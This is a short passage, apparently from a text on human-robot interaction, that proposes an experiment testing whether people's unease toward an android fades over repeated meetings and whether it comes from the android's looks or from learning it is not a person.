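Three meetings in an hour may be too few to show whether the unease disappears, and Złotowski and colleagues recommend spreading sessions over several days. Such a study could also test whether the unease comes from the android's strange looks or from discovering that it is not a person and no longer attributing a mind to it. Researchers could tell half of the participants in advance that they were about to meet an android and let the others find out for themselves. If the discovery causes the unease, the participants who were not told should be more disturbed at the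 first meeting, and the two groups should react alike from the second onwards. If the android's looks cause it, the warning should make little difference at any meeting.
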